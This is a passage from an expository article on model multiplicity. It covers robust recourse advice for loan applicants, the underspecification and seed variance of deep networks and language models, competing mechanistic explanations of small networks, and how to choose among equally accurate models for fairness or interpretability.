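ElliCE's advice was the most reliable, and on FICO it also required smaller changes from applicants than the advice of Interval Abstractions, its nearest competitor. On German Credit, all three methods were at least 97% robust, so the choice between them mattered little there. All the methods in the table are designed to give robust advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much larger ElliCE's recommended changes are than those from an ordinary search for the smallest change.

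Advice had to move applicants the least to keep working under retrained networks. Protecting them against deliberately altered weights took 43% more distance on FICO and 50% more on Diabetes. A lender that only ever reruns the same training procedure could therefore give less demanding advice than one that might switch to any good model, but it would have to know in advance that it won't switch. The experiments tuned each method on validation records to do well against alternative models, while a lender usually has to guess what its next model will be like. *ElliCE* suggests starting with a tolerance of about 10% above the original loss, a rule of thumb that doesn't predict how the lender's model will change.

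### Choosing the models and the advice together

A lender could instead keep several good models and decide by majority vote. If most of the models reject an applicant, each of those models may have a different counterfactual, a change to the application that would reverse its decision. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, using two credit datasets and the COMPAS data. They drew groups of 10, 20 or 30 networks from a pool of 150 and took one counterfactual from each network. The majority's counterfactuals nearly always included at least one that failed under another model in the majority. If only those that worked under the entire majority were kept, up to 70% of people got no advice.

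Their own method uses computational argumentation, a formal way to work out which of several conflicting claims can be accepted together.

1. Each model makes a prediction for the applicant and supplies one counterfactual.
2. The method tests every counterfactual on every model.
3. It records a conflict between any two models whose predictions differ, and between a model and any counterfactual that fails under it.
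4. It finds groups of models and counterfactuals that have no internal conflicts and can defend themselves against outside ones, then selects the largest group. That group supplies both the decision and the advice.

Developers can rank the models, for example by accuracy or simplicity, so that a lower-ranked model cannot exclude a higher-ranked one. The version with the strongest guarantees adds a model and its own counterfactual to the group only as a pair. It always returns at least one pair, and every counterfactual it returns works under every model it returns. This guarantee assumes that each model starts with a valid counterfactual, and it doesn't cover models left out of the group or models the lender trains later.

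As a trade-off, the method can overrule the majority. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, models 1, 2 and 3 refuse a loan, and models 4 and 5 approve it. The counterfactuals of models 1 and 3 fail under model 2, and that of model 2 fails under model 1. Models 2 and 5 share the top rank. The only defensible groups are then model 2 alone and models 4 and 5 together. The method selects the larger group, so the applicant gets the loan.

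This result is hard to justify to an overseer. The refusing models yield conflicting advice about what she should change, but that conflict has no obvious bearing on whether she would repay. If the approvals and refusals in the example were swapped, the method would refuse an applicant whom three of the five models would approve.

The method can also discard good advice. Suppose the lender applies it to the three models in the income-and-deposits table, ranks them equally, and takes as each model's counterfactual the smallest change that would reverse its decision. One model's counterfactual, raising both features by 0.2, works under all three. But the counterfactuals of the rival and its mirror image each fail under the other two models, and the method can include a model in the group only with that model's own counterfactual. The largest group is therefore a single model with its counterfactual,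 and the method picks one of the three at random. The applicant has a two-in-three chance of getting advice that fails under both of the other models.

In the experiments, the method always found advice that worked under the selected models. With 30 unranked models, it was about as accurate as a majority vote on COMPAS (85.8% against 85.9%) but less accurate on the smaller credit dataset (68.2% against 70.9%). Ranking the models by accuracy removed this gap. However, the ranking used the same test cases that measured the final result, so that result probably overstates how well the method would do on new applicants. The paper also doesn't report how much people would have to change to follow the advice, so the method can't be compared with ElliCE on that measure.

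### Whether following the advice changes the outcome

These experiments all edit a record and score it again. They test whether the advice would still work under a new model, but not whether a person who followed it would be more likely to repay. Advice can meet one of these conditions without the other, so an overseer needs to check both.

*ElliCE* gives an example from the German Credit dataset of a 44-year-old man who asked to borrow 10,127 Deutschmarks over 48 months. The robust method first recommended a smaller, shorter loan and being about 54 years old. After the developers held constant his age and other features he couldn't reasonably change, it recommended borrowing 7,073 marks over about 35 months and registering a telephone. A smaller loan may well be easier to repay, but registering a telephone probably doesn't affect repayment, even if past borrowers with registered telephones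 repaid more often.

Advice can work under every model in the Rashomon set and still not improve the outcome the models predict, because they all learn from the same records. If everyone in the data with a registered telephone also had a steady job, but the data didn't record employment, every good model might use the telephone as a substitute for employment. Registering a telephone could then get an applicant approved under all of them without making the applicant more likely to repay.

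Conversely, following advice to pay off a debt might actually reduce an applicant's risk of default, yet a new model that relies more on her credit history might still reject her loan application.

Advice that only raises the score may also stop working over time. Suppose many applicants increase their monthly deposits by moving money back and forth between accounts. Deposits will then predict repayment less well among new borrowers, and a lender that retrains on their records will probably give deposits less weight. Later applicants who follow the same advice may be refused. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest basing recommendations on models that represent causes, which would help with both problems, but a lender would need more than ordinary loan records to establish what causes repayment.

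### Honouring advice under the deployed model

A lender might reply that this multiplicity doesn't matter to the applicant. The lender used one model to refuse her, and the advice correctly describes what she needs for approval under that model. Models the lender never deployed don't affect her application, so meeting their requirements too would be unnecessary work. In the income-and-deposits example, robust advice would have her make a change 2.4 times as large as the deployed model requires.

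The reply is sound if the lender assesses her with the same model and threshold when she returns. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, who identified a stable model as one of the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. To make that assumption true, the lender has to commit itself in one of several ways.

- It could keep the model and threshold unchanged until a stated date. This is simple to explain, but it delays improvements and could leave a known fault in place.
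- It could replace the model but keep the old one for applicants who return with advice. The lender would have to store the old model with its threshold and data processing, and be able to run them again.
- It could promise approval to anyone who meets the stated conditions by the date, whatever any model predicts. The applicant then has the firmest assurance, and the lender takes on the risk that she is no longer a good borrower.

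Any such promise also needs to cover changes in the rest of her record. Her income, balances and other debts will change over six months, and if she makes only the smallest change needed for approval, even a slight deterioration elsewhere could lead to a refusal. The lender could advise more than the minimum change, or agree to ignore deteriorations below a certain size. It would also reasonably exclude fraud and serious new problems, such as a bankruptcy, from the promise.

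The cost of honouring old advice depends on why the lender changed its model. If the new model performed only as well as the old one, the lender has little evidence that the new model's refusals are better than the old model's approvals, so honouring the advice should cost little on average. But if the lender retrained because borrowers' behaviour had changed, or because applicants had learned to raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers, the old approvals could be expensive. A lender that expects such changes should give its advice a short expiry date, or recommend only actions that it has good reason to think improve repayment.

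If the lender has not committed to honouring its advice, the advice only describes how the model worked on the day of the refusal, and the lender should say so. In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework for people whose recommended changes became more demanding after a model update. An applicant may also have grounds to contest the refusal itself, but whether the lender must honour its advice is a separate question.

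Before a lender switches models, it can largely check whether the advice it has already given will still work. It can apply the recommended changes to each person's record and score the results with the new model. If the new model rejects 300 of 1,000 changed records, those 300 people could follow the advice and still be refused. The lender can approve them anyway if they follow the advice, warn them, or choose another model that performs equally well.

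## Deep networks: equal test scores, different behaviour and mechanisms

A lender that replaces a scoring model can check its old advice against the new model, because it knows which records to rescore. The developer of a deep network often doesn't know which inputs to check. The inputs are photographs, sentences or hospital records with thousands of overlapping features, and two versions of the network with the same test score may differ mainly on inputs that the test didn't include.

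D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, designed an experiment to find such differences, and later studies of repeated training build on it. It has four steps:

1. Keep the training data and the type of network fixed, and train several times, changing only the random seed or some other choice that ought not to matter.
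2. Confirm that the networks score almost equally on held-out records from the same source.
3. Give every network a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to expose behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not measure.
4. Compare the spread of stress-test scores with the spread of ordinary scores, and check whether one predicts the other.

A stress test can measure accuracy separately for each group of people, use inputs from a new source (such as a different camera), or edit an input in a way that shouldn't change the answer.

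### Two simple models

The paper begins with a model of an epidemic that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Suppose case counts grow at 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.7 with an infectious period of two days fits them (0.7 − 0.5), and so does a rate of 0.3 with ten days (0.3 − 0.1). In a city of a million people, the model then predicts a peak of about 45,000 people infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 300,000 with the second. More early case counts would not help to choose between the two pairs, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would. In the paper's own simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started, and some peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

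In the other example, which uses real data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Many variants are strongly correlated, so analysts choose one to represent each cluster, and the models differed only in those choices. The models did about equally well on British people held out of training, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, so a model's rank on the British group was a very poor predictor of its rank on the non-British group.

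### Deep networks under stress

For images, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. It also took BiT, a larger network that had already had a long first stage of training on general data (pre-training), and gave 30 identical copies a short later stage of training on the task itself (fine-tuning). The stress tests included digitally damaged versions of the same photographs.

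For language, the team pre-trained the BERT model five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are and another 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The stress tests measured reliance on gender stereotypes. For example, a network might rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The team calculated the gap between the two ratings for many occupations and correlated it with the share of women who work in each. A network that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero.

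| Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT | Accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 BERT, sentence similarity | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with employment statistics from 0.3 to 0.7 |
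| 100 BERT, pronouns | Accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with employment statistics from 0.26 to 0.51 |

The image rows show the widest spreads in the paper's tables. But with altered brightness, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.3 points. In the language rows, the ordinary score correlated only weakly with the use of stereotypes (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08). Whether the sentence-similarity system relies on gender therefore depends heavily on the seed.

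Another case is closer to the lender's because it concerns why a system makes a decision about a person. Here, a network predicts whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on the records of US veterans, using three kinds of network layer and five seeds for each. On a standard measure of how well the alarms pick out true cases, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6. The researchers then stress-tested the versions by shifting the time of day of every entry in a patient's record and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These details mostly reflect how the hospital works, since staff order extra tests at odd hours for patients they are already worried about.

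After the edits, the scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed reversed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times, and one was far more sensitive to the edits than the other. A doctor who asked why the alarm had sounded might learn that the timing of a test mattered a great deal under one network and much less under the other. The paper also describes a version trained without time stamps that was just as accurate on the ordinary test, so the hospital could have avoided at least the reliance on time stamps.

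### Failures that vary and failures that every run shares

Pixelation cut the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 2.4 points. All 50 networks did badly on pixelated photographs, and choosing the best of them would have recovered only a small part of the loss. The use of gender stereotypes is a different sort of fault, since some runs used them much less than others with the same accuracy.

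Sometimes the training data cause the same fault in every run. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have drawn the mark because of something the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model of those photographs has to use the ink. Retraining with a new seed would not help, and the developer would need photographs without ink or have to accept a lower score on the ordinary test. But if a fault is worse in some runs than in other, equally accurate ones, the developer can reduce it without losing accuracy on that test.

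A fault that every run shares may still be avoidable. The 50 image networks had the same architecture and training method, which might give them all a weakness that some other, equally accurate network would not have. D'Amour and colleagues say their experiment underestimates the problem because it changes little besides the seed.

Some of the spread in test scores between runs can also come from the particular test cases chosen. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller version's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that it would have been only 0.21 with an unlimited supply of test sentences. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from real differences between the trained models. For the smaller version, selecting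 the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores would have raised the average test score by only 0.09 points.

Small groups make this problem worse. D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten networks that classify skin conditions and found that accuracy on some skin types varied more across the networks than overall accuracy did. By their check, chance could easily explain the variation for one skin type (437 images, p = 0.29) but less easily for another (798 images, p = 0.03). They call these results exploratory.

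### Repeated training of language models

In the best-known language result, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a single pre-trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On ordinary held-out sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

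The stress test used pairs of sentences for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "the lawyer visited the doctor" but does not follow from it. On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best network did only modestly better. The networks varied mostly in one of the test's six main categories and were fairly consistent on the other five.

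According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the networks that did relatively well used syntax, while the rest treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words. The paper also cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. An ellipsoid around one network would therefore miss the other group entirely.

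Fine-tuning runs share whatever the pre-trained model already contains. To vary that as well, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pre-trained BERT from scratch with 25 seeds. On a test of pronouns and occupations, accuracy was 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the correlation with real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. They distinguish claims about one trained model (the "artifact") from claims about the procedure that produced it. For example, "BERT associates nurses with women" could be true of the downloaded copy but much less true of another trained with the same code.

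More recent evidence on larger models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pre-training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy and the linguistic information that the researchers could extract from inside the networks were generally stable across seeds. Answers to individual multiple-choice questions were less stable. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally popular options, two runs with that kappa would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

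Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variation in gender bias, but they attribute it to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. This objection partly applies to the BERT results. In D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun test, networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained version clustered together, so the differences between pre-trained versions were repeatable across fine-tuning runs. But those differences might be specific to the test's sentence templates, and another measure of gender bias could rank the same networks differently.

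Larger models may vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next token (roughly, the next word) differ between models trained with different seeds. During training, the predictions converged sharply, then diverged, then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Convergence was less reliable for rare tokens and for content words such as nouns than for common words like "the". This matters because names, amounts and diagnoses are content words.

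Networks with nearly equal loss can also make different predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models whose losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across seeds. Combining the predictions of several such models improved performance, so the models cannot all have made the same predictions.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports that both overall scores and individual predictions vary significantly between fine-tuning seeds on two collections of language tasks. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeats fine-tuning with three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, and traces the biases mainly to pre-training. If this holds generally, models fine-tuned from the same base model will look more alike than models pre-trained independently.

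Two comparisons of internal structure also found more similarity than difference. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the parts of a language model develop during training and found the same large-scale layout with four seeds, but it did not examine the smaller differences. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found that the pattern of similarity between a network's layers hardly changed across three seeds, but those runs started from the same pre-trained blocks, which would make them more alike. Two networks with the same broad layout could still perform different calculations.

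### Different algorithms for the same sums

Researchers usually study very small networks when they want to find out exactly what calculation a network performs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

The networks represent each number as a point on a circle. In the "clock" algorithm, a network adds the two angles. Writing w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, it can do this by multiplying coordinates:

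cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The "pizza" algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoints of 9 and 5, 8 and 6, and 12 and 2 all lie on the line across the clock face from 7 to 1, and each pair adds up to 2 on the clock. Every sum has its own line through the centre, like the cuts across a pizza, so a network can work out the sum from the line the midpoint falls on.

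This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, as 10 and 4 are, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on all the lines. When the numbers are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives a weak signal. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, but its score for the correct answer still depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Under the clock algorithm, the score does not depend on this distance, which helped Zhong and colleagues tell the two algorithms apart.

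They found that small changes in settings or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned from the same data. Networks with ordinary attention (the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions) tended to learn the clock algorithm, and networks with constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some networks ran both at once, and others used more complicated procedures. The contrast between the two main types therefore comes largely from architecture, and is better evidence of the wider Rashomon effect than of the effect of changing only the random seed.

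Whether these networks count as using different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that they all implement one abstract procedure, which combines several approximate answers to narrow down the sum. A researcher could use this shared description to predict the networks' answers, but to predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong, they might need to know whether it uses midpoints.

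Testing only the answers cannot distinguish two networks that get every sum right. With a modulus of 12, there are only 144 possible questions, and a clock network and a pizza network could answer all of them correctly. The difference appears only in the sizes of their scores or in their internal values.

### Several explanations of a single network

Researchers might disagree about how even a single trained network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) ask whether more than one mechanistic explanation, an account of the algorithm inside a network, can meet the usual standards for the same network. They trained small networks on logical functions so they could check every candidate explanation.

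A network with four hidden neurons, simpler than the ones in the paper, illustrates the problem. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it should output "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It outputs "yes" when the total in the last column is above 0.5.

| a, b | Neuron 1: max(0, a + b) | Neuron 2: max(0, a + b − 1) | Neuron 3: max(0, a − b) | Neuron 4: max(0, b − a) | Neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3 + neuron 4 |
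|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often explain a network by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself. One researcher might switch off neurons 3 and 4, see that every answer is still correct, and conclude that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Another might switch off neurons 1 and 2 instead, get the same result, and conclude that it checks for "a without b, or b without a". Both circuits reproduce the network's behaviour, and no smaller circuit does.

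Saying that the network does both, and including all four neurons in the explanation, would settle which circuit to choose here, but not how to interpret it. Neuron 1 can be read as "at least one input is 1" or as "the number of inputs that are 1". If the researcher keeps only neurons 1 and 2, both readings correctly predict the network's answer, even after she copies in a neuron's value from a different input.

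Throughout their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also tried the reverse strategy, which starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a matching pattern in the network's internal values. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match it in more than one place. The networks were tiny, so the results do not show how many explanations a large language model has, but there is no obvious reason why a larger network would have fewer.

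Sparse autoencoders, which break a trained network's internal values into many features that people can label, have a similar problem. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite evidence that retraining the autoencoder with a new seed gives a different set of features. The language model has not changed, so the instability is in the explanation method, like SHAP's dependence on its background sample.

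Ambiguity about how one network works needs a different remedy from differences between networks. Training 100 more networks on modular addition would show how often each algorithm turns up, but not which of two explanations of one network is right. Stricter rules for accepting an explanation might settle that, but the next training run could still produce a network with another algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique. Engineers who can use one explanation to predict what a network will do and change it reliably may not mind that another works equally well. An overseer who has to state the reason for a decision can't ignore the second explanation so easily, because it might give a different reason.

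### What the proposed remedies fix

A stress test lets a developer measure whether a network meets a requirement. If the hospital requires that alarms not depend on the time of day, it can shift the time stamps and reject any network whose alarms change too much. Within the limits of the test, this establishes how that network behaves when the time stamps change, but little else. When D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen language stress tests on BERT networks, the results were mostly weakly correlated, except between tests designed to probe the same thing. A network that handles spelling mistakes may still fail at negation. Two networks can also pass the same stress test using different mechanisms, as the clock and pizza networks would.

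Training networks to rely on different features, as Teney and colleagues do, can reveal alternatives that the developer hadn't thought to test for. In one experiment, three networks gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions about photographs, but relied on different parts of the pictures. The evidence for this is a map of important regions made by a post-hoc method, so it depends partly on that method. When asked whether the man to the right of a hammer in one photograph was wearing glasses, all three networks wrongly answered yes, although the maps highlighted different regions for each.

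A developer who trains a set of diverse networks learns that the data allow several solutions, but not which one to use. Teney and colleagues stress that ordinary validation accuracy cannot settle this without further assumptions. She needs some other basis for choosing, such as a test set from the setting where the network will be used, or an expert's judgement about which features are relevant. She can then combine the chosen features in a single network. Without such a basis, her choice remains arbitrary.

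Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, propose to build the explanation into the model. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of concepts between the main network and its output. The concepts come from a fixed library of over 33,000, which the company assembled from millions of documents and used to label the training data. For each possible next word, the model's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and a remainder that no concept accounts for:

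score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

The training also hides words at random, so the model has been trained on the kind of input used to test what happens when a word is missing. Madsen and colleagues present this as a response to explanatory multiplicity. Each run of their procedure will produce different internal weights, but the concept library, the way of marking a word as absent and the rule for adding up contributions stay the same.

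This fixes the form of the explanation, but its content can still differ between runs. Suppose two runs both give a word a score of 2.0. In one, "medicine" contributes 1.2, "law" 0.3 and the remainder 0.5. In the other, "medicine" contributes 0.2, "law" 1.0 and the remainder 0.8. Both sums are exact and use the same library, yet the main reason for the score differs. The shared interface makes this disagreement easier to see than it would be in two unlabelled lists of features. To measure how often this happens, the company could retrain the model with several seeds and compare the contributions, as Brunet and colleagues did with Shapley values for credit decisions.

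The labels can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution would still be numerically correct, but the label would be incomplete, and in another run the same concept might carry something else. They do not claim to explain everything that happens before the concept layer, so an overseer might learn that "medicine" raised a word's score without learning why the network identified the text as medical. The company reports that the model performs within about 10% of the benchmark average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is evidence that such a design is practical, but it does not show that the explanations would survive retraining.

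### What a few training runs can show

Nobody can list the good versions of a frontier language model the way researchers list good sparse trees, because a network's weights are continuous. Many versions would also be duplicates, since reordering the neurons in a layer of ten gives over 3.6 million sets of weights with identical outputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) calls a full list infeasible even for multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) claims the first method for approximating a Rashomon set in vision, and the method applies to networks designed to be interpretable.

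Randomly switching off parts of one trained network many times, and treating each thinned version as another model, can produce a large sample quickly and with less compute than training each model separately. But all of the versions come from a single training run, so they are unlikely to include a network that reached a separate basin. For example, a sample made from one of McCoy and colleagues' less successful BERTs is unlikely to include one of the more successful ones.

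Retraining avoids this limitation but takes much more computation. Each of Sellam and colleagues' 25 pre-training runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. The largest repeated-training project that van der Wal and colleagues mention produced ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters each. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests whether a short first stage on artificial strings improves later language training, ran most of its experiments only once because of the computation required. It used three seeds for just one important configuration, with 3 billion parameters. The overall benefit was similar across those seeds, but the models' ability to repeat text word for word improved in only two of the three.

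A few runs can prove that a training procedure produces different behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Two of the ten largest models in *PolyPythias* were outliers with sudden jumps in their training loss. If one run in five behaves unusually, a sample of three runs will include no unusual run about half the time, and a sample of ten will include none about 11% of the time. A developer would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in one run out of 50.

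Small numbers of runs are more useful for testing a change to the procedure, provided that models with and without the change are compared seed by seed. Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 BERTs on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random, to weaken stereotypes. The correlation with employment statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.26 on average, and most seeds improved. But correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so a developer who compared a treated model with an untreated one from a different seed could have concluded that the treatment made the stereotypes worse.

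For a frontier model, the affordable option is usually to repeat the fine-tuning from one pre-trained base. If the resulting models produce different reasons for the same decision, the developer knows that fine-tuning does not fully determine those reasons. If the reasons agree, the agreement may come from the shared base, and models fine-tuned from a second base could still produce different ones.

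## Choosing among equally accurate models on purpose

A developer who has trained several equally accurate models still has to deploy one. If she picks the top scorer, a negligible lead in accuracy also determines how fair the model is, how easily people can understand it and what reasons rejected applicants are given. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, see an opportunity here, because she can choose by something else that matters to her without losing accuracy.

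Suppose one of the lender's equally accurate models relies on length of credit history and another relies on card balances. An applicant can pay down a card in a few months, but she can only wait for her credit history to grow. The lender could deploy the second model so that more of the people it refuses can take steps to qualify later. Recourse research usually takes the model as fixed and looks for the easiest changes an applicant could make to be approved. Black and colleagues point out that choosing a different model is more direct.

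### A written rule for the choice

Multiplicity also takes away a justification that lenders had while people believed that a single model was the most accurate. A lender can't defend a refusal by saying that it used the best model available once the applicant knows that an equally accurate model would have approved her. According to Black and colleagues, two US laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, require lenders to state the main reasons for a refusal. But a lender has to justify how it decides only if it faces a charge of disparate impact, which means that a practice unintentionally disadvantages a protected group.

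One proposed remedy is a "meta-rule", a written list of what an acceptable model must do, with a reason for each item. An example for loans requires over 95% accuracy, features taken only from recent banking activity, and near-equal true positive rates across demographic groups. (If "positive" means that a borrower repays, the last condition means that the model approves about the same share of the borrowers who would repay in each group.) The rule should name the result the developer wants, so a lender that wants a smaller racial gap in approvals has to require one explicitly. Deleting race from the inputs may leave the gap unchanged, because other features carry much of the same information.

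Several models will usually satisfy the rule. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a finding that extra selection criteria do not remove multiplicity in deep networks, because they have so many adjustable parameters. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a government agency take a majority vote among the qualifying models, since it has a special duty to be consistent. For private lenders, they see a case for each lender picking a qualifying model at random, because lenders that all used the same majority vote would all refuse the same people. They consider a random draw less arbitrary than an unconsidered choice, because somebody decided to use chance and can defend that decision.

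### The case for interpretable models

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* recommends choosing an interpretable model, one whose workings a person can follow directly, from the equally accurate ones. It gives a geometrical argument that such models exist, which assumes that every complicated model has a simple one nearby that makes similar predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold 50 of these neighbourhoods without overlap, it must contain at least 50 simple models. The assumption is reasonable for decision trees, because a shallow tree can often approximate a deep one fairly well. The argument is weak if the Rashomon set is tiny, as it can be when the outcomes contain no noise.

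The paper's main example is the home-equity dataset that FICO released for a contest in explaining black boxes (models too complicated for a person to follow). A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, as did an additive model that sums separate scores for 11 features. Boosted trees reached 72.3% and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%. The organisers had thought that no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. Rudin argues that interpretable models can also match black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. This does not apply to images and text, where neural networks have a clear advantage according to the 2024 paper.

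With an interpretable model such as the seven-leaf tree, the lender can read the reasons for a decision directly from the model. A post-hoc explanation of a black box might attribute a refusal to factors A and B when other factors caused it. A simple model fitted directly to the borrowers' data would also work better than a simple approximation of a black box. The approximation has to copy all the black box's quirks, while the direct model only has to predict repayment, which is too noisy for most of those quirks to help. For these reasons, the paper argues for interpretable models by default in many high-stakes decisions, with exceptions such as tasks where nobody needs a reason.

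But the lender could have chosen another interpretable model that gives different reasons. The table gives the paper's figures for how heavily three models of the FICO data rely on three of the 23 features. A value of 1.18 means that scrambling the feature raises the loss by 18%.

| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
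| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

A person can follow both of the last two models, since logistic regression is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve. Logistic regression relies most on how much of their credit limit people use. The additive risk model hardly relies on that feature, though it may get similar information from related features, which these figures would not reveal. An applicant with a nearly full credit card could therefore be told that this was the main reason for her refusal under one model and not be told about it under the other, and both explanations would be true of their models. So interpretability ensures that the lender reports its model's reasons correctly, but not that the records support those reasons better than another good model's.

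Interpretable models make the choice between them easier. According to the 2024 paper, users are rarely satisfied with the first one they see, because its flaws are visible to them. Ordinarily, the developer then has to formulate a new training problem for every complaint, but if she has a list of all the good models, she can filter it instead. For example, loan officers might insist that the predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise. She discards every tree that breaks this condition, and if none remains, no tree of that kind can meet the condition and stay within the accuracy tolerance. The paper describes an interactive tool for this purpose, TimberTrek, which displays the 1,365 best sparse trees for the COMPAS data.

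An expert who picks the tree that matches her beliefs adds information that the records lack. That is a good reason for the choice if her beliefs are right, but citing the chosen tree later as evidence for those beliefs would be circular.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Fairness is the criterion with the most legal weight. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes the final step of a disparate-impact case in the United States, where a firm has justified a practice that disadvantages a protected group, but the plaintiff can still propose an alternative that would serve the firm's goals equally well and cause less disparity. Multiplicity makes such alternatives likely to exist. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for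 them.

An applicant whom the lender would have approved under its original model might complain that she was denied the loan because the lender searched for an alternative. *Model Multiplicity* responds with legal scholar Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to have a firm choose a particular model over an equally accurate one. The same argument supports applicants whom the original model refused, since the lender had no accuracy-based reason to prefer that model either.

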